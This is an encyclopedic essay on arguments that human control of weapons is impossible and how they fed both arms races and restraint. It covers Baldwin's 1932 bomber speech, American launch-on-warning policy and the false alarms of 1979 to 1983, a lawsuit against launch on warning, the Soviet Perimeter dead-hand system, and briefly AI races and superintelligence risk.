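# Claims That Human Control Is Impossible, and Their Effect on Arms Races and Restraint

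## What is said to be impossible, and the arguments built on it

In debates about weapons, an impossibility claim is a statement that people cannot keep a weapon under control, or cannot reach an agreement that would do so. This is a stronger claim than that control is difficult or expensive. Politicians and strategists have made such claims about bombers, nuclear missiles and artificial intelligence (AI), and have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Some conclude that their own country should get the weapon first, others that nobody should have it. In Britain between 1932 and 1934, both camps argued from a single sentence in a speech by Stanley Baldwin, the leader of the Conservative Party.

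### Control and the loop

Human control is the ability of people to decide whether and how a weapon or AI system acts, and to stop it in time. People may be able to stop a weapon without deciding what it attacks, and the military terms based on "loops" reflect this difference. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, under which a human is in the loop when the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each specific target. A human is on the loop when the weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own but a person can step in and halt an attack. Humans are out of the loop when they have no part once the system is running. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition covers every weapon with humans out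 of the loop, and also a supervised weapon whenever the supervisor does nothing.

The meaning of "human control" is unsettled. Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in varying terms, but according to the Arms Control Association they share no agreed definitions of how AI tools may figure in nuclear operations. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that human control is an important constraint on weapons that use AI. In the same document it opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear legal definition. Whether control is impossible therefore depends on which form of control is meant. For example, an operator who cannot approve every shot in an engagement lasting seconds may still choose when and where to switch the weapon on.

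A restraint norm is a shared expectation that states will not build, field or use something even though they could. Unilateral deployment means fielding a weapon without waiting for rivals to agree on limits, whether to get ahead of them or to catch up. An arms race is a competition in which each side builds faster because it expects the other to. Two governments can therefore race over a weapon that neither much wants if each is sure the other is about to build it.

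### Five claims, and what "cannot" means in them

Five impossibility claims recur.

- There is no time to decide. An attack arrives before leaders can weigh the evidence for it. This is the usual defence of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead has landed.
- Nobody will be left to decide. The enemy's opening blow may kill the leadership or cut it off, so somebody has to arrange retaliation beforehand. Dead-hand systems exist for that case.
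- People are too slow for machines. The leaders are alive and the operator is at the console, but an operator who must approve each shot loses to an opponent whose weapon needs no approval.
- The system is too capable to constrain. People make this claim about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. What they fear is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer constrain what the system does.
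- No agreement would hold. Rivals will cheat, verification (the means by which the parties check on one another) will miss it, or war will sweep the treaty away.

The claims about time, survivors and speed are all claims that a person cannot take part at the moment of decision. People can still decide in advance, and a machine that carries out their standing orders remains, in a loose sense, under their control. With superintelligence, the worry is that even this control would be lost, because no order given in advance would bind the system. The claim about agreements concerns governments rather than machines.

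Saying that control "cannot" be achieved rules out responses that weaker claims leave open. If control is merely hard, the answer is better engineering and more training. If it requires giving up money, trade or a military advantage, the argument is over who should give them up. If it is not yet available, there is a case for waiting or for funding the research. All of these are a waste of effort only if control is impossible, so the word "cannot" helps advocates who would rather not discuss them. In claims about agreements, "cannot" often means "will not". No law of nature prevents governments from keeping a treaty, so the speaker is predicting their choices, and often belongs to one of those governments.

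### Two arguments from one premise

Here is the case for unilateral deployment with all its premises on the table, which is seldom how anyone presents it:

1. People cannot control the weapon where it matters.
2. Rivals will deploy it anyway.
3. Being second is worse than the risk that everyone shares once the weapon is in service.
4. No agreement to hold back would last.

Therefore, deploy first.

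The case for restraint opens with the same sentence:

1. People cannot control the weapon where it matters.
2. A weapon that nobody controls endangers everyone, including the side that fields it.
3. That shared danger is worse than being second.
4. Governments can hold back, either by agreement or because each sees the danger for itself.

Therefore, nobody should deploy.

Both arguments contain the impossibility claim, so their disagreement must come from something else. In each, the claim rules out fielding the weapon only under control, or only once control is ready, which leaves a government to choose between an uncontrolled weapon and no weapon. If "impossible" is weakened to "not yet possible", that option returns. Advocates of restraint then have to make only a small change, from "never" to "not until control is ready", while advocates of deployment can no longer claim that waiting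 gains nothing and must base their case for speed entirely on competition with rivals.

Most of the disagreement is over whether coming second is worse than sharing the danger of an uncontrolled weapon. A government that believes the shared danger is worse has no reason to follow a rival that deploys, because a second uncontrolled weapon would add to that danger. It could sensibly abstain even without a treaty. If a government believes coming second is worse, its choice depends on whether an agreement would hold, since only an agreement lets it avoid coming second without racing. Payoff models of AI races quantify how the two outcomes compare.

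The claims that rivals will deploy anyway and that no agreement would hold are also used to support each other. Each government that makes these claims in public gives the others some evidence that they are true. Both may be correct, but they are not independent, so a sceptic should count them as one reason.

The deployment argument also has an internal tension that the restraint argument lacks. The more seriously one takes the loss of control, the greater the shared danger becomes, and the harder it is to argue that being second is worse than that danger. An advocate can still argue this about a weapon that operates without human control but serves its owner's purposes, as the designers of a dead-hand system intend. If nobody can constrain the machine, it is difficult to see what owning it first would mean.

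Some arguments in these debates confuse two meanings of "control": control of a machine, so that it does what its operators want and stops when they say, and control of an arms race, so that governments build no more than they have agreed to. Neither implies the other. Governments may be unable to halt a race to build a perfectly obedient weapon, and a machine that no operator could steer might be fairly easy to refrain from building if it needs rare materials or enormous factories. The conclusion of "nobody can control this, so nobody can stop it from coming" therefore does not follow, because the meaning of "control" changes from the first sense to the second. The two are connected causally, because governments or companies in a hurry skimp on the work that would keep the machine under control.

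In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out the American case for developing AI quickly. Some writers hold that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, a US congressional commission proposed in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level general AI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not dispute the risk of losing control, but they challenge the other premises. They argue that at most one party can win, and it may not be the United States; that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence; and that a race would invite a "race to the bottom" on safety, with human survival at stake.

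Rendall and colleagues' argument for restraint requires only that humanity *could* lose control, not that control is impossible. This is an advantage of arguments for restraint in general. But they also note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, cannot easily be counted, which could cause rivals to miscalculate. This is just as much a problem for verifying a treaty, though they think advanced AI might itself help with the monitoring.

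### Baldwin's bomber

Baldwin spoke in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932, the eve of Armistice Day, while a Disarmament Conference was meeting in Geneva. He was Lord President of the Council, not Prime Minister, but he led the party with by far the most seats in the governing coalition, as the historian Brett Holman points out on his blog, Airminded (2007). Clement Attlee, the deputy leader of the Labour Party, had moved a motion for an immediate and universal reduction of armaments. Baldwin closed the debate, and the motion failed by 402 votes to 44.

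The official record, Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1932), gives the arithmetic behind Baldwin's famous claim that "the bomber will always get through". Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or more, so the defenders of one large town would have to watch tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air. Baldwin asked his listeners to calculate how many aeroplanes they would need to have much chance of catching the odd raider in a hundred cubic miles of cloud and fog. "It cannot be done," he concluded, and he said no expert in Europe would say it could. He wanted ordinary people to understand that nothing could protect them from air attack, whatever anyone promised. The only defence, he said, was attack, which meant having to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

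Baldwin's statement is only a limited example of a claim that human control is impossible. Human control has two parts, deciding and stopping, and he denied only that the people under the bombers could stop them. He never suggested that bombers would disobey their crews.

Baldwin then said that the time wasted on the agreements under discussion at Geneva had reduced him to despair. If the size of aircraft were limited, he argued, scientists would make a powerful bomb the size of a walnut. If bombing civilians were forbidden, air forces would still attack munitions works, which stood among houses. Even if all bombing were forbidden, a desperate nation would bomb anyway, because "the stern test of war will break down all conventions". He said that Britain had protested at poison gas in the last war and soon used it. It had also gradually abandoned the Declaration of London, a pre-war code for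 naval warfare, until nothing was left of it by 1916. When a colleague objected that nobody had ever ratified the Declaration, Baldwin answered that Britain had still regarded it as binding.

By this point he had made most of the argument for deployment: nobody can stop the weapon, the side that bombs more slowly loses, and agreements will not hold. Yet he said he was firmly convinced that, if it were possible, "the air forces ought all to be abolished". This was consistent with his distrust of agreements, because the ones he had ruled out were promises not to *use* bombers, which a desperate government can break overnight if it still has them. A ban on *possessing* bombers would leave it none to use. The obstacle he saw was the airliner, which could serve as a makeshift bomber, so he wanted the air powers to study whether they could bring civil aviation under control. Airminded reads the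 speech as offering a slender hope, though it is usually taken as a counsel of despair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) puts it among the most misunderstood of famous speeches.

The end of the speech is hard to reconcile with the middle. Baldwin told the House that some instruments are "so terrible that mankind has resolved not to use them", and that he knew of at least three inventions proposed in the last war that nobody ever used. If so, the stern test of war had not broken down every restraint. He did not name the three, so it is hard to tell whether conscience or a more mundane reason kept them out of use. Even so, they were a counterexample to the premise about agreements that he had stated minutes earlier.

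He also treated several claims of impossibility as if they were equally strong. He said flying could not be abolished because mankind had never gone back on a new invention, which is a generalisation from the past. His claim that bombers could not be intercepted was true of the equipment of 1932. The claim about international control of civil aviation was untested, since by his own account "the subject has never been investigated". A week later the government did propose an investigation. By March 1933 he was telling the Commons that such control must not hamper the fullest development of aviation (Hansard, 1933), which is an objection to its possible effects rather than a claim that it was impossible.

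People noticed at the time that Baldwin's speech did not recommend any particular policy. The Spectator (1932) called it a psychological triumph with both ends of its practical argument "left in the air", and asked whether he meant to propose abolishing flying. Winston Churchill agreed with Baldwin about the danger but complained that he had raised an alarm without offering a solution, according to a March 1933 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

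Others soon drew their own conclusions from the phrase. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019) traces its use in British newspapers. In 1933 it appeared in readers' letters about disarmament, always with approval. In 1934 it appeared more than five times as often, and just over half of those appearances were in the last third of July, when Baldwin himself presented a plan to expand the Royal Air Force.

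Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1934) records Baldwin's defence on 30 July of the plan for 1,304 aircraft in place of 844, at a cost of £20 million over five financial years. The speech contains most of the deployment premises. Other countries were expanding their air forces. In four years France had added between 300 and 400 aircraft and the United States 240, while Britain had added 42. Britain had held back its own 1923 programme to set an example, and nobody had followed. The Disarmament Conference had sat for two and a half years without any sign that its members would stop rearming. Baldwin said he would much rather have reached parity by agreement at a lower figure. He was reluctantly defending unilateral deployment as a way to catch up, and he never argued for being first.

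Attlee answered Baldwin by citing Baldwin's own speech of 1932. He said Baldwin had told the country that there was no defence and could not now propose to defend it. Lord Ponsonby, who led Labour in the House of Lords, had made the same point a few days earlier. He said the matter would be different if vast spending on an air force could guarantee the nation's safety, but "this Air Force is no defence". Airminded notes that nobody in the exchange, including Baldwin, disputed that the bomber would always get through. Baldwin took this as proof that Britain needed parity in the air, while Labour concluded that arming was futile.

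Labour's reasoning differs a little from the general restraint argument. Labour held that British bombers would not make Britain safer and would revive the competition, but not that they would endanger Britain directly. The Liberal Herbert Samuel instead challenged the premise about rivals. He said that Russia was arming against Japan and France was a friend, which left Germany, and the government had given the House no information about Germany. His demand for information was fair, because "rivals will deploy anyway" means little until someone says which rivals. But later events supported Baldwin's position on Germany.

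To justify his aeroplanes without giving up his phrase, Baldwin had to change what it meant. He now said "Some will always get through," but argued that a strong defence would make an attacker ask whether the attack was worthwhile. No admiral could promise that submarines would never sink a food ship, yet nobody proposed scrapping the cruisers for that reason. He cited the last German air raid on London in the First World War, in which many of the raiders turned back at the coast and the defenders brought down a quarter of those that crossed it. An MP had given the House similar figures the previous November, saying that only 13 of the 33 machines in that raid got through (Hansard, 1933). Read this way, the phrase is true and fairly harmless, since nobody had doubted that some bombers would get through. People had been frightened in 1932 by the thought that enough of them would get through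 to destroy a country. Attlee, who had listened to the 1932 speech, said he had not had the slightest doubt of what it meant.

The war tested both readings. By day, the defenders did what no expert in Europe would say could be done, without filling the sky with fighters. With radar, pilots knew roughly where to look and did not have to search all the cubic miles in Baldwin's arithmetic. Sir Hugh Dowding, who commanded the fighters, wrote in his official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), that the radar stations were about 30 miles apart and had an average effective range of about 80 miles. They could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, so smaller sets covered the gap, and volunteer observers tracked the raids once they had crossed the coast. The Germans stopped sending heavy bombers in mass formation by day because of what Dowding called "shattering losses". The claim that bombers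 could not be stopped had ruled out this kind of defence, leaving the two arguments with only a bigger bomber force or a treaty.

Baldwin was right for longer about bombing at night. Douglas (1948), Dowding's successor, reports in his despatch, *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, that in the two months to the start of November 1940 the defences claimed to have destroyed 79 night bombers, about half of one per cent of the sorties they believed the Germans had flown. On 14 November, eight years after Baldwin's speech, the Luftwaffe sent 509 bombers to Coventry. The British official history, in its chapter *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, finds that 449 of them reached the city. British fighters flew more than 120 sorties that night without shooting down any aircraft.

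The bombers did not bring the ruin that Baldwin had predicted. He had said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more of the destruction than any other force. The Coventry raid killed about 550 people and severely damaged 21 important factories, but even the worst-hit were expected to be producing again within weeks. Douglas judged that eight months of night raids neither broke the public's spirit nor stopped production from growing. The claim that bombers would get through was separate from the claim that they would decide the war, and the politics of the 1930s depended on the second.

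The night defences did improve. Radar light enough for a fighter to carry had been under development, on and off, since 1936, so "not yet possible" would have been accurate for much of the decade. From early 1941 new ground sets let a controller steer a fighter close enough to a bomber to use its own radar. In the great London raid of 10 May 1941 the defences claimed 28 bombers, roughly five per cent of the attacking force and about ten times the rate of the previous autumn. These claims were unconfirmed, and on that clear night most came from single-engined fighters whose pilots found the bombers by eye. The raids then tailed off, mainly because Germany was moving its bombers east to attack Russia. Douglas conceded that the losses had not been enough to stop the offensive. He was confident that they soon would have been, but he was judging his own command, and the bombers left before his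 prediction could be tested.

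## Launch on warning and the claim that leaders have no time to decide

Unlike a bomber, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) cannot be recalled after launch, and one fired from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour. Advocates of launch on warning therefore argue that by the time a president is certain of an attack, the missiles needed to retaliate may already have been destroyed, so the president has to order a launch on sensor data alone.

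American officials also speak of "launch under attack". Some used the term to mean waiting for confirmed explosions before launching, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it the same definition as "launch on warning", according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that has published many of the declassified documents on the subject.

### The minutes in an attack

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained how the American warning system worked at the time. Satellites detected the infrared glow of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles, which gave a check based on a different physical effect. The data went to four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which assessed the threat, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska,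 which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If the data looked odd or threatening, duty officers conferred by telephone. A second conference brought in more senior officers, and a third brought in the president. By October 1980 nobody had convened the third.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the older radars about 15. In 1975, analysts at RAND, a defence research institute, estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, would reach high altitude seven minutes after the president's decision. Together, these figures give a rough timetable for a Soviet ICBM attack on the Minuteman silos.

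| Minutes after Soviet launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Satellites detect the rocket motors |
| 15 | The northern radars detect the missiles |
| 23 | Last moment for a presidential order, if Minuteman needs seven minutes to get clear |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

All the human work has to fit between about minute 5 and minute 23. Around 1970, Commander James Martin, a naval officer, similarly told a government advisory committee that the president might have "about 20 minutes" to decide. But officers need part of that time to compare sensor data, hold conferences and find the president. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, estimates that President Carter would have had three to seven minutes for the decision itself.

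Missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive sooner. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987*, Garwin, a physicist and long-serving government adviser, said they would probably take 10 to 15 minutes to reach the silo fields. Subtracting RAND's seven minutes leaves three to eight for detection, assessment and decision. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon rang William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom later wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

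The two timetables concern different targets. In the mid-1970s Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy silos. They threatened Washington, command posts and bombers on their runways. The missiles that could destroy silos took the full half hour to arrive. A president worried only about losing the Minuteman force therefore had more time than the shortest figures indicate.

Procedure also caused some of the shortage of time. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes to transmit and carry out a launch order, including 11 for the crews. The Air Force had set those 11 minutes so that no crew would try to launch before all of them were ready. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later the best-known critic of launch on warning, told the National Security Archive that the figure was out of date and that crews needed three minutes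 at most. The difference of at least eight minutes is longer than the time Burr estimated for the president's decision.

### "Use them or lose them"

Minuteman silos were fixed, so Soviet planners could locate them exactly. The danger grew when both sides began putting several warheads on one missile. An interviewee in the archive of the Boston broadcaster WGBH said that two Soviet warheads could very reliably destroy a Minuteman carrying three, so an attacker would destroy more warheads than it used. Against the planned MX missile, two warheads could destroy ten. The interviewee called this "self-induced vulnerability" because the United States had chosen to put so many warheads on so few launchers.

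The New York Review of Books recounted the scenario that worried the Defense Department. A surprise attack destroys the land-based Minuteman missiles, the only ones thought accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. The president can then retaliate only with submarine missiles aimed at cities, knowing that American cities will be next. Launching the Minutemen before the Soviet warheads arrive avoids that choice, but the president would have to act based on sensor data, and to anyone on the ground the United States would appear to have started the nuclear exchange.

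In 1970 Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of Cold War planning, set out three options for the United States if its missile silos became vulnerable: develop the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but accepted that the United States might "be forced" into it. His third option shows that it would still have had a choice. Moving to sea meant giving up the land-based force, and Nitze treated that drawback as if it made the option impossible.

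Some proposals would have made launch much more automatic, leaving people less and less to do, though none took them out of the decision altogether. In 1968 SAC's planners called firing on warning "the best military answer" to one kind of Soviet attack, in which submarine missiles would burst above the silos and pin the Minutemen down. They conceded that it was "politically unacceptable", but hoped that new sensors and "streamlined" presidential procedures would make it acceptable. Safety rules and crew checklists would then have to change too. In the mid-1970s the Air Force planned to make the capability credible by launching a test Minuteman from California in response to a satellite's warning, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the demonstration. A Pentagon study of 1978 found that relying on the tactic would require a way to pass launch authority quickly to some briefed and surviving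 person if the president could not be reached.

The same study rejected launch under attack as a substitute for better-protected missiles. It accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but said that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, nonetheless had launch under attack added to the American war plan on 1 October 1979, two days before Odom's telephone call, as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. Odom wanted it removed. He wrote that autumn that the warning system was "just not good enough" and that the option aimed American missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty.

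### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, less than six weeks after the option took effect, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. According to Brown's account for Carter, passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. By then or soon after, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

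Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat. He found the incident reassuring on the whole, because the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Other evidence is less reassuring. The National Security Archive reports in a later collection of documents that, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with an all-clear within six minutes. Hartinger (1980), the general commanding NORAD, told the Air Force's chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

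The best-known story from these years concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In the version that former CIA director Robert Gates published, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack by 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Gates wrote that Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter, who would have had only a few minutes to decide how to respond, when a third call reported that the other warning systems showed nothing. The details should be treated with some caution, because Burr dated the episode to 1980, while the later *3 A.M. Phone Call* dated it to November 1979.

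The failure of June 1980 was in a communications device at NORAD. To keep its lines open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip costing under 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, has pieced together the night of 3 June from declassified papers:

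- At 2.25 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200.
- At 2.27 SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD reported all clear a minute later, and the crews shut the engines down.
- At 2.31 SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's showed 200 submarine missiles at 2.37, and shortly after 2.39 it showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly landed already.
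- At 2.49 the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
- The conference ended at 2.57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

The duty officers at all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give the officers' three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern expected in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. On 6 June the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

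The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since people had corrected the machines' errors. Podvig gives the people less credit, because they followed their checklists for half an hour even though they could see from the satellites and radars that nothing was coming. He can find no good reason for the second conference, and he thinks having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Podvig has the stronger argument on procedure. Until that June, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and the instructions were changed only afterwards to require a comparison with the sensors under most conditions. But the senators' conclusion still holds for launching a Minuteman, which, unlike starting a bomber's engines, cannot be reversed.

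The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported a handful of American missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds had fooled its sensors. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says the system had gone into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty that night, spent most of his working time fine-tuning its software, so he knew how far to trust it. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and reported a false alarm. He made this judgment before the best evidence, from ground radars, could arrive. The radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but they detected nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

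Another officer in Petrov's place would not necessarily have started a war. Soviet planners at first thought their warning systems too poor for launch on warning, and built their forces to ride out an attack and then retaliate. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved. How much Petrov's decision mattered depends partly on how far that change had gone by 1983.

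In all three cases a few minutes were enough to reject a false warning, because the other sensors contradicted it or the numbers made no sense. This is evidence against the claim that people have no time to judge, but it is weaker evidence about the harder case, in which two sensors agree and a president has to decide whether to fire. McDonnell Douglas's analysts had called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". The American failures of 1979 and 1980 did not prove them wrong, since the faults were in the computers and communications and the sensors showed no attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan worried that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, more nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

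### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a Californian, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asking the federal courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime. He attached the Hart and Goldwater report to his complaint. He argued that a launch before any confirmed attack would start a war, which only Congress may declare, and that the policy delegated the president's power as commander-in-chief to a computer. His lawyer said Congress could cure the first defect by voting its approval, but not the second.

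The district court dismissed the case in July 1984. On appeal to the Ninth Circuit, in *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985), the government did not defend launch on warning on its merits. Its lawyer said the issue was not whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" but whether a court should consider it at all. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave to Congress and the president the matters the Constitution assigns to them, and said those matters included military and diplomatic policy.

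One judge told the government that only Congress can declare war and that spending money on a system does not amount to congressional approval. Another doubted that the complaint clearly stated whether the capability existed. Johnson's lawyer answered that it did, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", and suggested amending the complaint. One judge also said that the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent. Litigation over launch on warning was still before the Ninth Circuit in 1988, and no court ever held the practice unlawful.

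Taken literally, the claim about computers was wrong on the public evidence, since Hart and Goldwater had written that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to the warning system. One of the appeal judges restated Johnson's theory in a stronger form, reasoning that if nobody can control the response once the warning comes, installing the system is itself the decision to fight. The people who wrote the procedures would then be responsible for the war, which explains why Johnson wanted Congress to have a say while there was still time. Whether the president's few minutes amounted to real control was a factual question that never came to trial.

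### Where the shortage of time comes from

Missiles in silos are vulnerable because they stay in one place. If an enemy cannot find submarines at sea, a president with enough of them can wait to see whether the warheads land before deciding how to respond. Bombers also give a president more time, because they can take off on warning and be recalled. The same reasoning lay behind an outburst by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, when a general justified a new warning satellite by saying that it would allow launch on warning. As a witness remembered it, McNamara said the United States would never do that while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive.

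Henry Kissinger pointed out in 1975 that a Soviet strike on every Minuteman silo would still leave the United States with submarines and bombers to reply. RAND's analysts thought the survival of the ICBMs was not worth "such an awesome commitment" as launch on warning. *Launch under Attack* (Steinbruner, 1984) treated the pressure to adopt the policy as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. On this view, the pressure came from the forces the two sides had built, not from the speed of missiles as such.

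Even submarines that would survive an attack need someone able to order them to fire. In 1981 Reagan's Pentagon studied a case in which attacks on American command centres and communications came only three and a half minutes after the first Soviet missile emerged from the sea. No combination of systems and procedures could make it possible to assess the attack, decide on a response and order it in that time. The same fear of losing its leadership led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliation.

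The 1981 finding also counts against launch on warning. If leaders have no time to decide, they have no time to decide to launch, and the study rated the chance of carrying out the option as "extremely low". The policy requires a situation in which leaders have enough time to assess, decide and fire, but too little to wait and see. An ICBM attack on the silos without a strike on the command system would be such a situation. This case is narrower than the general claim about time, and it assumes restraint that an enemy may not show.

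Defenders of launch on warning have mostly argued from deterrence. Brown wrote in 1970 that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because the attacker might use up warheads on empty silos. Garwin, a critic of the arms race, also saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence in his 1979/80 *International Security* article on Minuteman's vulnerability. On this view, the United States need never launch on warning as long as Soviet planners think it might. Ford's officials therefore preferred to leave Moscow unsure, and Reagan's 1981 directive aimed to leave it with "strong uncertainty". The directive also ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

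Defenders can add that if the United States absorbed a strike before responding, it would lose most of its ICBMs, some of its communications and its best chance of hitting urgent military targets, and the president would have to decide amid the destruction. This is their strongest argument, but it weakens when one considers what the missiles saved by launching early would hit. Odom had complained that the option targeted empty silos, and Garwin said in the 1987 interview that a Soviet Union that had struck first would surely have its remaining missiles ready to launch on warning. Those missiles could not be destroyed before they launched. There are other military targets, as Brown noted, but few would justify such a quick decision.

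One weakness of the argument from uncertainty is that a bluff about launch on warning persuades only if the satellites, crews and checklists can carry out a launch, and a false alarm could then lead to one whatever the official policy was. K. Wayne Smith, who worked for Kissinger, also warned that the posture might encourage one side or the other to act hastily in a crisis. If both sides can launch on warning, each side's safety also depends on the quality of the other's sensors. Brezhnev had that in mind when he wrote to Carter after the November 1979 alarm that "there should be no errors in such matters".

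### Present postures

The United States keeps its Minuteman missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called that readiness an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", and Barack Obama later called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the missiles' readiness. Burr noted in 2001 that Congress had barred the executive from taking the missiles off alert since 1996, so the president's shortage of time has been partly due to law. Officials have long said that the country does not rely on launching on warning, but they have kept the ability to do it.

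Russia is more open about launch on warning. Vladimir Putin described something close to a counter-strike on warning in October 2018, and Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which he revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. The Soviet Union's practice is better documented than Russia's. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that at the arsenal's peak thousands of warheads were ready for use at short notice. Forces that ready could either launch on warning or wait, which is one reason outsiders still disagree about what Moscow would do.

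China's posture is changing. For decades it kept a small nuclear force and planned to retaliate only after an attack. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power repeated its earlier finding that China is moving towards launch on warning. A month earlier, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency reported that China had already built infrastructure and command structures to support it. Both assessments come from China's rival, the United States. As recently as 2023, most of China's strategic forces had not adopted launch on warning, and Chinese strategists were debating its merits.

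Chinese arguments for launch on warning resemble the American ones of the 1970s. Better US missile defences and long-range conventional weapons make it less certain that enough Chinese missiles would survive a first strike and reach their targets. Chinese military writers have treated launch on warning as consistent with the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would have fired already, but this holds only if the warning is correct. Some analysts see another drawback for Beijing, because having only minutes to act would give the army more influence over a decision that the Communist Party has always kept for itself.

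## Dead-hand systems and the claim that no leader may survive to decide

A leader who waits to see whether incoming warheads land may not live to order retaliation. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leadership, in the late 1970s. American officials encouraged this fear. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target, and officials leaked that part so that Moscow would hear of it. NATO was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin thought they might reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

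The Soviet response was Perimeter, a dead-hand system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed or isolated the national leadership. Work on it began before PD-59, so the directive and the Pershings can at most have made the project more urgent.

### How Perimeter worked

Bruce Blair, the critic of launch on warning, made the system public. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. His account and Hoffman's together give this sequence:

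1. Activation. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership switches the system on. The general staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles.
2. Sensors. Instruments look for seismic and other signs of nuclear explosions.
3. Loss of contact. Other devices register whether communications with the general staff have gone dead.
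4. The duty crew. Three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground have a checklist with three questions. Is the switch on? Are the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders cut? Is there evidence of nuclear strikes? If all three answers are yes, the officers may launch.
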